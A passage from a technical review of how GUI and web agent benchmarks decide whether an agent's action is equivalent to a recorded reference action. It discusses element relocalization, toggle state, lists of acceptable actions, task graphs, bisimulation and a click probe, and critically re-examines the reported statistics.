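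They then scored three vision-language models that turn an instruction into a point on the screen. One score counted only points inside the target's box, and the other also counted points on the equivalents. The two scores differed by at most 0.26 points across all the steps. But on the steps with a visible equivalent, the second score was 12.6 to 20.3 points higher when the models received the overall task and the previous actions. There are only about 63 such steps, so the gap comes from roughly 8 to 13 clicks per model. Models often choose the equivalent when there is one, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

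The 1.3% is a lower bound, and probably a very low one. On Gitea, duplicate links affected more than six times as many targets as labels did. If the same ratio held in Mind2Web, about 10% of click steps would have an equivalent. If the models also gained as much on those extra steps, their overall scores would rise by about 1.2 to 2 points instead of 0.26. Both assumptions are guesses. Deng and colleagues describe full page archives that include the raw HTML, so someone could probably recover the link targets and count the equivalents instead of guessing.

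### Finding the same element after the page changes

The six checks work only when both elements are on the same version of the page. If a demonstration is a few months old and the agent runs on the current website, the test first has to find the reference element there. Software testers have long had this problem, because automated tests break when a redesign changes an element's `id` or its place in the DOM.

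One of the best-known solutions is an algorithm called Similo, which Kluge and Stocco (2025), in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*, tested again on old and new data. Similo compares the old element T with every element C on the new page and picks the one with the highest score:

Similo(T, C) = Σ wᵢ × similarity(T.aᵢ, C.aᵢ).

Here aᵢ is one of 14 properties, wᵢ is its weight, and each similarity is between 0 and 1. Five properties have a weight of 1.5: the tag, the `name` attribute, the `id`, the visible text and the nearby text. The other nine have a weight of 0.5: the class, the link address, an image's alternative text, two versions of the DOM path, whether the element is a button, and its location, area and shape. The highest possible score is 5 × 1.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 12. Similo requires an exact match for properties that tend to change completely, such as the `id`.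 It compares most text by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other.

This score measures whether two elements look like the same element, not whether they do the same thing. A shared link address adds only 0.5 points, while a shared tag and visible text add 3. Two "Delete" buttons in neighbouring rows will therefore score highly, while a photo and a title that open the same page may not. Similo is useful for finding the reference element on the new page, and the six checks can then compare that element with the candidate.

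An extension called VON Similo (for "visually overlapping nodes") is designed to handle controls made of several nodes. It groups two nodes if the area they share is more than 85% of the area they cover together and the centre of one is inside the other (Nass, Alégroth and colleagues, 2023, *Robust web element identification for evolving applications by considering visual overlaps*). For example, a menu item made of a link and two `span` elements can become one group. For each property, VON Similo compares all the values in one group with all the values in the other and keeps the best match.

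The grouping works for clicks but can fail for typing. *Improving web element localization by using a large language model* (2023) has an example in which a `div` and the `input` inside it look like one element, and the method treats both nodes as equally correct. A click on either will probably put the cursor in the field, but a script that tries to type into the `div` may fail. Every node in a group has the same merged properties and so gets the same VON Similo score, which means the score can't be used to identify the `input`.

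Kluge and Stocco measured how often each method found the exact node and how often it found at least an overlapping one.

| Test data | Method | Exact node | Overlapping node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 809 pairs, versions 1 to 5 years apart | Similo | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| | VON Similo | 77.5% | 89.2% |
| 10,376 pairs, versions 4 months apart | Similo | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| | VON Similo | 91.0% | 98.9% |

Similo and VON Similo are about equally good for testing clicks, where any node in the group will usually do, but Similo is clearly better for typing. The age of the demonstration matters more than the choice of method, since Similo's exact error rate is 1% after four months and 13% after one to five years. Many elements in the larger set hardly changed, so the 99% result is less impressive than it looks. On the 2,012 pairs whose usual identifiers had stopped working, Similo found 95.8% and VON Similo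 83.9%. All these elements come from home pages, so the results may not apply to long forms and tables.

Nass and colleagues reported a large advantage for VON Similo, with 94.1% accuracy against 82.3%. But they asked a different question, whether a given pair of elements matched, and half of their pairs were random mismatches. VON Similo wrongly matched about 3% of those. Kluge and Stocco object that a real page has around 800 elements, so a method that accepts 3% of wrong ones will almost certainly accept at least one. An equivalence test compares one pair at a time, so the 3% is more relevant here than in software testing. But when an agent picks the wrong element, it tends to pick a plausible neighbour of the right one rather than a random element, and VON Similo is likely to wrongly match those more often.

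Similo's remaining errors are mostly of this kind. On Zoom's home page, the "Join" link became a `button` between September 2022 and January 2023, and Similo instead selected "Sign Up Free", which was nearby and still had the old tag. Kluge and Stocco also describe new "Sign up" buttons where "Log in" buttons used to be, and icons that swapped positions. Similo always returns some element, even if the original is gone, so a test that relies on it should return no verdict when the best score is low.

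Kluge and Stocco also used an automatic search to tune the weights, which raised the exact match rate on the larger set to 99.7%. The tuned version drops the class and gives the visible text a weight of 2.8. They cross-validated the result but warn that the weights may still fit these websites too closely.

### Icons and hidden handlers

Icons are hard to compare because they often have no text, and the same icon can do different things. Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HATS*, give the example of "plus" icons, whose effect depends on where they appear. In an online shop, one plus might add another teapot to the basket while another creates a new wish list. If both buttons have the accessible name "Add", the role-and-name check can't distinguish them.

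A test could also check the surrounding elements. It could compare the row, form or heading that each icon belongs to, and reject a match between icons in different rows. This prevents some false acceptances, but it can't establish that two icons in the same row do the same thing. Shao and colleagues' matching function takes the state and the two actions as input, and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the actions match.

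Scripts can cause both false rejections and false acceptances. A separate script can attach a click handler to an element without leaving a trace in the HTML. A plain `div` may then open a product page although the algorithm finds nothing clickable, which leads to a false rejection if UNKNOWN counts as a mismatch. A script can also stop a link from opening its address and show a pop-up instead. If another link to the same address works normally, the algorithm will wrongly accept the pair.

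A test with access to the live page can use the browser's debugging tools to find an element's handlers, but this may not show whether two elements have the same effect. Many pages use one handler for a whole list, and the handler reads an item number from the element the user clicked. Two "Remove" buttons then run the same code but remove different items. To predict the difference, the test would have to work out what the code does with the number, and it is usually easier to run the code.

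### Toggles

Even the same-node check fails if the two clicks take place in different states. If a person clicked a switch to turn Wi-Fi on, but Wi-Fi is already on when the agent arrives, the same click turns it off, and doing nothing gives the right result. This rarely matters when the agent sees the recorded screens, because the switch is then in the same position for both clicks, but it does matter when the agent runs on a live device or website.

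Agents make this mistake often. In *See, Think, Act*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) collected 40,918 labelled toggles from phone screenshots and wrote two opposite instructions for each, such as "turn on notifications" and "turn off notifications". One instruction requires a click, and the other is already satisfied, so the agent should declare the task complete. Most of the agents they tested, including one based on GPT-5, chose the correct action less than half the time. All the agents tended to click even when the toggle was already in the right position.

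Confusion about state explains only part of the low scores. When a click was needed, the three general-purpose models nearly always chose to click but hit the toggle only about 20% of the time. Some of the labels are also wrong, since two other models produced them and a manual check of 200 found that 91% had the correct state. The tendency to click is still a serious problem for an equivalence test that ignores state, because the test will approve the clicks that these agents get wrong. None of Similo's 14 properties records whether a switch is on, so finding the element again doesn't reveal its state.

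A better test would compare the value each click produces. For the teapot's checkbox, it would convert the person's click to "set `c7` to ticked" by reading the state before the click and reversing it. It would convert the agent's click the same way, using the state of the agent's page. If the box was already ticked there, the agent's click becomes "set `c7` to unticked", and the two actions no longer match. The test can also accept an agent that leaves the ticked box alone, if the scorer allows doing nothing to count as a match for a reference action.

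## Listing the acceptable actions for each step in advance

Position rules and structural checks compare the candidate action with a single reference action. An annotator can instead list every action that should pass at each recorded step. If the person clicked the magnifier icon, for example, the annotator can add pressing Enter to the list for that step. The scorer accepts the candidate if it matches any entry on the list, so it needs no general rule about Enter keys and icons.

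### How MobiBench builds its lists

Im, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *MobiBench*, wrote such lists for 508 phone tasks in 66 apps. The benchmark has 4,173 screenshots and 12,339 accepted actions, an average of 2.95 per step. The 27 annotators were not experts, and pilot studies showed what they found hard. They struggled to choose one default action when several looked plausible, and to think of alternatives from scratch. They were better at extending a list that someone else had started and at striking out wrong entries. Im and colleagues designed four stages around this:

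1. Take an existing recording as the default path, so that no annotator has to choose one. The recordings come from four earlier benchmarks: LlamaTouch, MobileGPT, Meta-GUI and AndroidWorld.
2. Ask two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for every action on each screen that could reasonably bring the goal closer.
3. Have annotators add valid actions that the models missed and delete wrong or redundant ones.
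4. Have three annotators check each step independently, and keep the actions that a majority accepts.

The second-stage prompt includes the goal, the screenshot, the elements on the screen, and a request for all possible actions, "not just a single path to the goal". Its sample answer for one screen lists clicking one element, typing "winter" into another, and swiping.

### Returning to the default path

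The accepted actions on a list often lead to different screens, and recording all of those screens would take a lot of work. Im and colleagues estimate that covering every valid route through the 105 tasks from AndroidWorld would mean visiting about 6,533 pages, compared with 991 for the default paths.

MobiBench avoids this by returning to the default path after any accepted action. Suppose the task is to book a flight. The default action is to tap "Search flights", but the agent types the destination into a search bar, which is also on the list. The scorer marks the step correct and shows the agent the screen that follows "Search flights". It also rewrites the agent's history to show that the agent tapped "Search flights", so that the history matches the screen. The agent completes the task if it chooses an accepted action at every step.

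This method assumes that an agent that always chooses a valid action is in effect following a correct path. But some valid actions make less progress than others. If the button the agent needs is already visible, the list might still include swiping to look for a quicker option. An agent that swipes will then see the screen that the button opens, although on a real phone it would still be on the same page. An agent that swiped at every such step could pass the task even though its actions would not have completed it on a real phone. How often this happens depends on how strict the annotators were about swiping.

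### Agreement with human judgement

Im and colleagues tested their lists on the 105 AndroidWorld tasks, using m3a, a simple phone agent that ran on GPT-4.1. AndroidWorld is a live benchmark with code that checks the app's state, so they could compare the lists with those checks as well as with a single recorded path. Three people judged the agent's live runs.

| Method | Tasks passed | Agreement with people |
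|---|---|---|
| Single recorded path | 16.18% | 50.15% |
| MobiBench's lists | 33.97% | 94.72% |
| AndroidWorld's live checks | 30.63% | 94.90% |
| Human judgement | 32.27% | |

The single path missed half of the agent's successes, and the lists brought the total close to the human one. The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, though. They match this formula to within rounding:

agreement = 1 − |method's pass rate − human pass rate| / human pass rate.

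For the lists, this is 1 − 1.70/32.27, or about 94.7%. The formula compares only totals, so a method could pass entirely different tasks from the ones people passed and still score 100%.

A breakdown by the number of elements on the screen shows that the errors partly cancel.

| Average elements per screen | Tasks | Single path | Lists | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 43 | 20.93% | 41.86% | 46.51% |
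| 26 to 40 | 46 | 6.5% | 21.73% | 24.39% |
| More than 40 | 16 | 29.16% | 47.91% | 17.36% |

On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, which the benchmark calls complex, the lists passed about 4.9 tasks too many. On the other 89 they passed about 3.2 too few, so the total was off by only 1.7. If we add the errors instead of letting them cancel, they come to 8.1 tasks, compared with the 34 or so that people passed, and agreement falls to about 76%. Agreement on individual tasks could be lower still, because errors can also cancel within each group of tasks.

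Im and colleagues attribute the excess over the human rate on complex tasks to the return to the default path. Annotators tend to record the shortest route, so an agent that chooses a longer one is moved back to the short one at the next step. The scores in the single-path column support this explanation, because they also exceed the human rate on complex tasks even though they give no credit for alternatives. Part of the excess therefore probably comes from showing the agent the screens of a good route, rather than from listing too many actions as acceptable. There are only 16 complex tasks, so each one changes the score by more than six percentage points.

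On tasks of 12 steps or more, however, the lists were too strict, passing 19.54% where people passed 24.52%. In a live run, an agent can open the wrong screen, go back and still succeed, but in MobiBench a single wrong action fails the task.

### Does a single path reject 66% of valid actions?

Im and colleagues say that the single-path datasets they drew on have up to a 66% chance of penalizing a valid action. This figure, 1 − 1/2.95, assumes that an agent picks evenly among the accepted actions. Agents don't pick evenly, because some valid actions are much more obvious than others, and the person who made the recording probably chose an obvious one too.

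Even if agents did pick evenly among the accepted actions, a single path would penalize a valid action at most 66% of the time. The rate would be lower if some steps had more accepted actions than others. For example, if half the steps had one accepted action and the other half had 4.9, the average would still be 2.95, but a single path would penalize valid actions 40% of the time (never at the steps with one accepted action, and 80% of the time at the rest).

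The task scores give a rough estimate of how often a single path would really reject an accepted action. Across the benchmark, GPT-4.1 in its best configuration passed 42.72% of tasks when scored against the lists and 27.36% when scored against a single path. It therefore took the default action at every step in 64% (27.36/42.72) of the tasks it passed with the lists. The average task has 8.21 steps. If each accepted action had the same independent probability q of being the default one, then q^8.21 = 0.64, so q is about 0.95 and a single path would reject about 5% of accepted actions. The tasks that GPT-4.1 passed were probably shorter than average, and if they had five steps each, the figure would be about 9%. If the rate were 66%, GPT-4.1's single-path score would have been close to zero.

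Rejections are unlikely to be independent, and if they cluster in a few tasks, the true rate is higher than this estimate. But the 14% that Ma and colleagues found in their hand check, with a different agent and rule, is also far below 66%.

Even a rate of 5% can change a comparison between models. GPT-4.1 beat the smaller GPT-4.1 mini by 10 points when scored against the lists of acceptable actions (42.72% against 32.68%), but by only 4.3 points when scored against a single path (27.36% against 23.03%).

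### AgentNetBench and success on live tasks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to desktop computers in *OPENCUA*. For their benchmark, AgentNetBench, they chose 100 recorded tasks from Windows and macOS, removed redundant actions and wrote the alternative actions by hand. A click must land inside a box around an accepted target, and a scroll must also go in the right direction. They judge typed text by counting single-character edits, as Similo does. Key combinations must match exactly, and the agent must declare the task finished at the right step.

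They compared the resulting step scores with success on OSWorld-Verified, a set of live tasks mostly run on Ubuntu, with a limit of 15 steps per task. They report a power law, in which live success is proportional to the step score raised to some power. This makes sense if a task requires k correct steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right with probability p then succeeds with probability p^k, so a small improvement in p has a large effect on success.

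| Model | AgentNetBench steps | Live tasks, 15-step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

These five models fall into two groups. The two Qwen models are general-purpose and do badly on live tasks, while the other three are built for computer use and do much better. Many different curves would fit two such groups. Among the three stronger models, OpenCUA-7B beats OpenAI's agent on recorded steps but loses to it on live tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that their OpenCUA models have an advantage on AgentNetBench because the models were trained on similar data with the same set of actions. These results show that the benchmark can distinguish a weak agent from a strong one, but they are little evidence that it can rank agents of similar strength.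 They also aren't evidence that listing alternative actions helps, since a score based only on the recorded actions might predict live success just as well.

### Any valid action or the person's own choice

AgentNetBench has far fewer alternatives than MobiBench. Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, evaluated agents on 1,208 of its steps and used a subset of 82 (about 7%) with annotated alternatives. Phone and desktop software differ, but I suspect most of the gap comes from how hard the annotators looked for alternatives.

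COGENT is a program that simulates how people use software, so it matters which of several workable actions a person chose. To close a window, one person clicks the close button and another presses Alt+F4. Chi and colleagues therefore use two measures on the 82 steps. The first is how often an agent chooses any annotated valid action. The second is how often those valid choices match what the person did.

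COGENT and a standard computer-use agent based on the same model each chose a valid action 50 times (61.0%). Of those 50 valid choices, COGENT matched the person in 16 (32%) and the standard agent in 9 (18%). This suggests that COGENT behaves more like a person, but the difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.45 to 30.02 percentage points.

By the same numbers, a single path would have rejected 34 of COGENT's valid choices (68%) and 41 of the standard agent's (82%). Both rates are higher than MobiBench's 66%, but they apply only to steps where annotators had found a real choice. If such steps are rare, a single path can reject most valid actions at those steps and still reject only a few percent overall.

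### Task graphs

In a task graph, the nodes are screens and the edges are the actions that lead from one screen to another. The scorer follows the agent's own action to the next node, so an agent that starts a longer route has to complete it.

*ElderBench* scores 119 of its tasks with the merged graphs described earlier. An agent passes if its actions lead to the final node and it then declares the task finished. Clicks can miss by up to 50 pixels, and typed text needs only an approximate match. Because the graphs are merged, an agent can also pass by taking a route that nobody recorded. For example, if two recordings pass through the search page, an agent can follow the first up to that page and the second after it.

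The best score on these tasks was 31.09%, compared with 76.15% on the benchmark's live tasks. *ElderBench* suggests that the graph may be partly responsible for the gap, because every action must match a recorded edge, while a live agent can recover by a route that nobody recorded. But the live tasks also differ in content and use different apps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap the graph causes.

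*ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also includes wrong turns. Its single graph covers 175 tasks in 21 apps, with at least two correct paths for each task. Vision-language models explored the main pages of each app, and people recorded the longer routes as screenshots. A model then filled in the actions between the screenshots, and people checked them. Finally, the researchers ran agents on the tasks and added the agents' mistakes to the graph. An agent can therefore click the wrong item, see the wrong page and go back. It passes if it reaches all the task's milestones, which are nodes that show a completed part of the task.

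The agents that Song and colleagues tested used an average of 1.9 different actions per node, not counting going back, going home or opening an app by command. The highest number was 17, on an app's home page. Song and colleagues take the low average as evidence that a graph of manageable size can represent what agents do. It does so for the agents they tested, but a new agent may try actions that the graph lacks.

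MobiFlow models tasks as directed acyclic graphs, meaning that no path returns to a node it has left. This works well for requirements about order, such as entering an address before paying. But if the nodes are screens, the graph can't represent an agent going back to an earlier one.

### Deciding when two screens are the same state

A graph's reliability depends on which screens it merges. Suppose one recording adds a teapot to the basket, returns to the shop's home page and then goes to the checkout, while another visits the home page before adding the teapot. If the graph merges the two home pages, it contains a route from the home page to the checkout that never adds the teapot, and an agent could pass by following it. If the graph merged no screens, it would reject agents that sensibly combine parts of the two recordings.

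ColorBench merges screens in two stages. First, a language model describes each screenshot, and software selects pairs with similar descriptions. A vision-language model then judges whether an action that changes the state separates the two screens. For example, the pages before and after a tap on "Follow" may look almost the same, but they become separate nodes because the button has changed. Two copies of a page that differ only in their recommendations become one node. People check the results. This procedure can detect visible changes, but it would probably merge the two home pages above if neither displayed the contents of the basket.

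Bisimulation is a stricter criterion, related to the MDP homomorphisms described earlier. Two states are bisimilar if every action has matching immediate results in both and leads to states that are themselves bisimilar. *Action-Conditioned Bisimulation for GUI Agent Memory* (Zhang, Song et al., 2026) turns this definition into a test that uses only an agent's recorded experience. The test is designed to decide whether experience in an agent's memory from one page applies to another, but building a task graph requires answering the same question.

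For states s and t and an action a that the agent has tried in both, they define the distance

d_a(s, t) = ⅓ Σ |ρ(s, a) − ρ(t, a)| + γ TV(P_B(s, a), P_B(t, a)).

The first term compares three probabilities, each written ρ: that the action completes the task, that it ends in failure, and that it makes progress, meaning it leads to a state with no recorded way back. The second term compares where the action leads. P_B gives the probability of landing in each group of merged states, and TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two such sets of probabilities. The weight γ is 0.8 in the experiments. The distance between the two states is the largest d_a over all actions tried in both, and the states merge if it is at most 0.30.

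Suppose "open settings" always makes progress from s and always leads to group X. From t, it makes progress and leads to X eight times out of ten; the other two times, it makes no progress and leads to group Y. The distance for this action is 0.2/3 + 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.23, which is low enough to allow s and t to be merged. If a second action leads to entirely different groups from s and t, its distance is at least 0.8, and the states stay separate no matter how small the distance for the first action is.

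The definition of the groups refers to the groups themselves, so the procedure runs in rounds. It first merges states using only the immediate results, then recalculates the distances with those groups and merges again. It stops when nothing changes or after a set number of rounds.

Zhang and colleagues compare only the actions tried in both states, because an action tried in one state alone provides no evidence about the other. States with no tried action in common never merge, but states with only a few in common can merge wrongly. For example, if the agent has tried the "Help" link on two checkout pages but "Pay" on only one, the pages can merge based on "Help" alone, even though "Pay" might work on only one of them.

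The test can also wrongly merge the open and closed states of a menu. Suppose one button opens the menu when it is closed and closes it when it is open, and pressing this button is the only action the agent has tried in both states. Pressing it never completes or fails the task, and it doesn't count as progress because pressing it again reverses the effect. The immediate results are therefore the same, so the first round merges the two states. In the next round, pressing the button in either state leads to the merged group, so the destinations also match and the states stay merged. But choosing a menu item might complete the task, and the agent can do that only when the menu is open. The test misses this difference because the agent has never chosen the item in both states.

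To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues also require the two pages to have the same label. The label combines the form of the goal, the roles of all the elements on the page, and the parts of the goal that the agent can fill in there. A page with an open menu has extra elements, so its label differs from that of the page with the menu closed, and the two can't merge. If a graph used for scoring merged them, an agent could choose the item without opening the menu first.

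In a test on ten kinds of small web task with a fixed language model, the agent succeeded in 72.3% of attempts without a memory, 70.8% with a memory that merged pages by appearance, and 78.2% with the bisimulation test. The gain came from tasks with tabs and similar controls, where pages look alike but respond differently to the same click. The experiment used a single random seed and measured the agent's success, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the bisimulation test would merge screens for scoring.

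### Valid steps and same-effect actions

These lists usually contain valid steps, but those steps need not have the same effect. In the sample answer from MobiBench's prompt, clicking an element, typing "winter" and swiping could all help, but they would normally leave the phone in three different states. Such a list is suitable for checking whether the agent is making progress, but not whether it is following an approved procedure.

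A task graph can distinguish actions that have the same effect from actions that are merely valid. If two actions lead from one node to the same next node, they have the same effect, provided the nodes were merged correctly. If they lead to different nodes from which the agent can still finish the task, both are valid but their effects differ. A plain list like MobiBench's doesn't store the resulting screens, so someone would have to carry out the actions to find out which ones have the same effect.

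### Why a list is never known to be complete

Finding one missing action proves that a list is incomplete, but checking can't prove that it is complete because there are too many possible actions. An agent can type any text into a search box, for example, and many different queries might find the right result. Software also has shortcuts that don't appear on the screen. A list also covers only the kinds of action its makers had in mind, so an agent with a new command may need new entries at every step.

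Checking the list by majority vote makes it more likely to omit correct actions that few people know. If each of three annotators has a 90% chance of recognizing an obvious valid action, at least two will accept it 97% of the time. If an unusual shortcut is familiar to only 30% of annotators, at least two of three will accept it just 22% of the time. The vote removes individual mistakes, but an agent trained on software manuals may well use the shortcuts it leaves out.

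When an agent fails a step, it can be hard to tell whether the agent made a mistake or the list is missing an acceptable action. GUI-OWL 7B, a small model trained to operate phones, passed none of MobiBench's tasks when every step counted, but passed 36.22% when Im and colleagues left out the steps that open the app and declare the task finished. They think the model probably had little practice with these actions because they occur only once per task in the training data. But a model that opens apps by tapping their icons would also fail wherever the list accepts only the command for opening an app. Someone would have to read the rejected actions to find out which explanation is right.

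Two teams can estimate how many valid actions they have missed by writing their lists independently. If one team finds 200 valid actions, the other finds 180, and 150 are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 200 × 180 / 150 = 240. The teams have found 230 between them, so about 10 are missing. This assumes that the actions one team finds are no more likely than others to be found by the other team. In practice, both teams will find the obvious actions and overlook the same obscure ones, so the true number missing is probably higher.

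## Carrying out both actions and comparing the results

If the software can still be run, a test can check directly whether two actions have the same effect, without a list. It carries out the reference action, restores the starting state, carries out the candidate action and compares what changed.

### The procedure

1. Restore the state in which the demonstration took the reference action, including the page, the login and any stored data.
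2. Carry out the reference action.
3. Wait for the software to settle.
4. Record what changed. This compact record is the outcome fingerprint.
5. Remove noise, such as clocks, adverts and session tokens.
6. Restore the state again, repeat steps 2 to 5 with the candidate action, and compare the two fingerprints.

Both actions must start from the same state, and restoring that state can be the hardest step. For many web pages, reloading is enough. For more complicated sites, Garg, Caples and colleagues, in *REAL*, built copies of 11 popular websites with fixed data and a fixed date. Each copy keeps its state in the browser's local storage, so resetting it is almost as easy as reloading and only requires clearing that storage. A desktop computer usually needs a snapshot of a whole virtual machine. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that snapshots are slow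 to restore and take up a lot of space, while replaying the earlier actions can lead to a different state. If each replayed action has a 99% chance of working as it did in the recording, a replay of 20 actions reaches the right state only about 82% of the time.

Carrying out the reference action twice is also worthwhile. If its two fingerprints differ, either the state wasn't fully restored or some noise remains, so a mismatch with the candidate action wouldn't show that the two actions have different effects.

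### A probe for clicks

Yuan and colleagues built a program, which they call a probe, to record what clicking does at each point on a page. It moves the mouse to the point, waits 120 milliseconds, records the page, clicks, waits again and records the page a second time. Because the mouse is already in place for the first record, a menu that opens on hovering appears in both records and doesn't count as a result of the click. Parts of the page that change while the page is idle don't count either.

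The fingerprint is the first of these outcomes that occurs:

| Order | Outcome | What the probe does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The browser starts to open another page | Cancels it; records the method, the address without session tokens, and the names of any submitted form fields |
| 2 | A new window or tab opens | Records it |
| 3 | The page sends a request that could change data on the server | Cancels and records it |
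| 4 | The browser shows an alert or asks for confirmation | Dismisses and records it |
| 5 | The page visibly changes | Records the change |
| 6 | None of these | Records "no effect" |

A visible change can be a change in the page's elements, in the text field that has focus, or in the number of open dialogs. It can also be a new address that a script sets without loading a page.

The order keeps the fingerprint simple when a click does several things, but it can hide a difference between two actions. Suppose one button sends a request to delete an item and opens the basket page at the same time, while another only opens the basket page. Both fingerprints would contain just the navigation, so the test would treat the buttons as equivalent.

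The waiting rule affects both speed and accuracy. The probe waits at least 250 milliseconds after a click, then up to 1.5 seconds more for requests to finish. The first version also waited for connections that were already open before the click. Gitea, the code-hosting application Yuan and colleagues tested, keeps one open permanently, so almost every click took the maximum wait. Each point took 3.4 seconds, or nearly an hour for 1,000 points. Yuan and colleagues then changed the rule to wait only for requests that start after the click. The two versions gave the same outcome for 99.4% of 60,995 points.

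### Irreversible actions

Cancelling requests lets the probe click "Delete" or "Place order" without deleting or buying anything. The server's data doesn't change, so the probe can restore the state by reloading the page. On Oscar, the open-source shop, even viewing a page can write to the database, so Yuan and colleagues added a component that undoes every database transaction. Both applications' databases were identical before and after the tests.

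A cancelled request doesn't show what the server would have done. Two links with different addresses may redirect to the same product page, but the probe never follows the redirects. It records two different addresses, which leads to a false rejection.

The probe can also wrongly accept an action because it records the names of submitted form fields but not their values. If a form sends its data in the request body instead of the URL, "approve" and "reject" buttons that differ only in the value they submit have the same fingerprint. As in the structural checks, comparing the values too would be safer.

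*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 153 tasks on 144 live websites, such as ordering goods and applying for jobs. A person first completes each task and identifies the final request, the one that would place the order or send the application. During an agent's run, the browser blocks any request that matches it and saves the request's whole content. A language model then judges the run, partly by comparing this content with that of the person's request, and treats values as matching if they mean the same thing.

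The browser blocked the final request in all 153 human runs and never blocked ordinary navigation by mistake. This is good evidence that the block works on the routes people took, but agents may take others. If a shop's "Buy now" button sends its order to a different address from the normal checkout, a block designed for the checkout could let a real order through.

*ClawBench* also leaves out tasks with several irreversible requests in a row, because blocking the first would stop the agent from reaching the second, and letting it through would have a real effect. An equivalence test on a live account has the same limitation, since it can record what an irreversible action would send but not what would happen next. On a private copy of the software, the test can let both requests through and restore the data after each.

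### Outcome maps

The probe can click points all over a page and record each result in an outcome map. It tests nine points inside each element's box, a point 3 pixels outside each edge, and a grid of points 48 pixels apart across the whole window. This takes about 1,000 clicks per page on Gitea and 700 on Oscar. If the map is coloured by outcome, a commit's code and its message have the same colour in Gitea's commit list, because clicking either opens the commit.

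Yuan and colleagues used the maps to check whether each element's box matched the area where a click works. They counted a mismatch if another element had the same outcome, if at least 10% of the box did nothing, or if a click just outside the box still worked. They found at least one of these mismatches for 17.7% of 4,970 working targets on Gitea and 31.2% of 1,224 on Oscar.

Most disagreements came from other elements with the same outcome. On Gitea, 748 targets had such an element, while only 127 had a large inert area. The total is also fairly stable. The Gitea figure falls to 17.4% without the pages where repeated clicks gave less consistent results. It falls to 16.1% if the researchers also drop every equivalence that rests only on a visible change, except those between a label and its control.

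These percentages measure how often a box is incomplete, but not how often that affects an agent's score. An agent that always clicked the centre of the recorded target would lose almost no points, however many duplicates the page had.

### Rejected clicks with the right result

To measure the effect on scores, Yuan and colleagues used the three vision-language models they had tested on Mind2Web. Each model received an instruction that named an element by its role and text, and chose a point to click. The probe then carried out the click and compared its outcome with the outcome of clicking the target.

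| Application | Model | In the box | Right result | Rejected clicks with the right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea (3,586 instructions) | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3% | 84.3% | 20.5% |
| | GTA1-7B | 81.1% | 83.2% | 19.9% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7% | 81.9% | 17.6% |
| Oscar (1,147 instructions) | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 91.3% | 93.0% | 34.0% |
| | GTA1-7B | 90.1% | 92.6% | 38.1% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 92.3% | 29.7% |

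About one in five of the clicks that the box rule rejected on Gitea, and about one in three on Oscar, had the right result. Accuracy rose by around two points for every model. On Oscar, GTA1-7B went from 0.17 points behind Qwen3-VL-8B to 0.26 points ahead, but both differences are far too small to show which model is better.

The two-point rise probably understates the number of correct clicks. On Gitea, the probe accepted 135 of GTA1-7B's clicks that the box rule had rejected, or 3.8% of the instructions. But the model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, because some of its clicks inside the box had a different outcome from the one on the map. Even clicks on the exact centre of every box had a different outcome 1.9% of the time, so most of the lost points are probably noise in the test, and the real improvement is likely closer to 3.8 points.

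Yuan and colleagues also divided the Gitea instructions by how many elements matched them. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Elements that match the instruction | Instructions | In the box | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, with the same result | 193 | 28.5–35.2% | 90.7–100% |
| Several, with different results | 301 | 29.6–35.2% | 28.9–33.9% |
| Only one | 3,092 | 87.8–90.0% | 86.5–88.6% |

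The models often chose a different copy from the annotated one. The probe accepted that copy when it had the same effect, but gave no extra credit when the effects differed. This is reassuring, because a test that simply accepted more clicks would also have raised the scores in the second row.

The table also shows a weakness in the experiment. At least 127 of GTA1-7B's 135 newly accepted clicks came from the 193 instructions in the first row. If the only instruction is to click the link "probe admin" and the page has five such links, nothing indicates which one the annotator boxed. The wording of the instructions could be to blame for most of these errors.

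Yuan and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the instructions as ordinary requests. For example, "Click the link '1.25.0'" became "Go to the admin configuration page". This made the task harder, and the share of clicks inside the box fell by 10 to 16 percentage points. On Gitea, 14.3% of the clicks outside the box still had the right result, down from 19.2% with the original wording. On Oscar, the share hardly changed, from 34.0% to 34.8%.

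The share of rejected clicks with the right result also rose for instructions whose original wording had matched only one element, from 2.8% to 6.8% on Gitea and from 16.4% to 30.6% on Oscar. Repeated text therefore does not fully explain the effect. However, the rewriting model had information about what each element did, so it tended to write instructions that named a result any equivalent link would produce. People often phrase requests this way, but not always. The researchers also read 100 of the rewritten instructions and found 10 clearly unsuitable, mostly because they invented search terms or described checkboxes as text fields.

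All these figures come from two web applications with many duplicate links. In a separate audit of screenshots, Yuan and colleagues found far fewer such clicks on phones and desktops than on the web, so the live results shouldn't be applied to those devices.

### Repeatability and failures

The probe repeated a random 10% of its clicks after loading each page afresh. It got the same outcome 97.9% of the time on Gitea and 99.8% on Oscar. On Gitea, a test that compared a click with an exact repeat would therefore show a difference about 2% of the time, which is a rough minimum for its false rejection rate.

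The errors cluster on certain pages. Repeatability was 80.9% on the worst Gitea page, and eight of the nine pages below 95% contained the comment editor. On Oscar, a text editor gave its elements new random identifiers each time the page loaded, so the fingerprints had to exclude them. A test should measure repeatability for each page, because a good average can hide a page where the test's verdicts are unreliable.

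Yuan and colleagues also checked 30 of the Gitea disagreements by hand and found two mistakes. With a sample this small, the true share of mistakes could be between about 2% and 21%.

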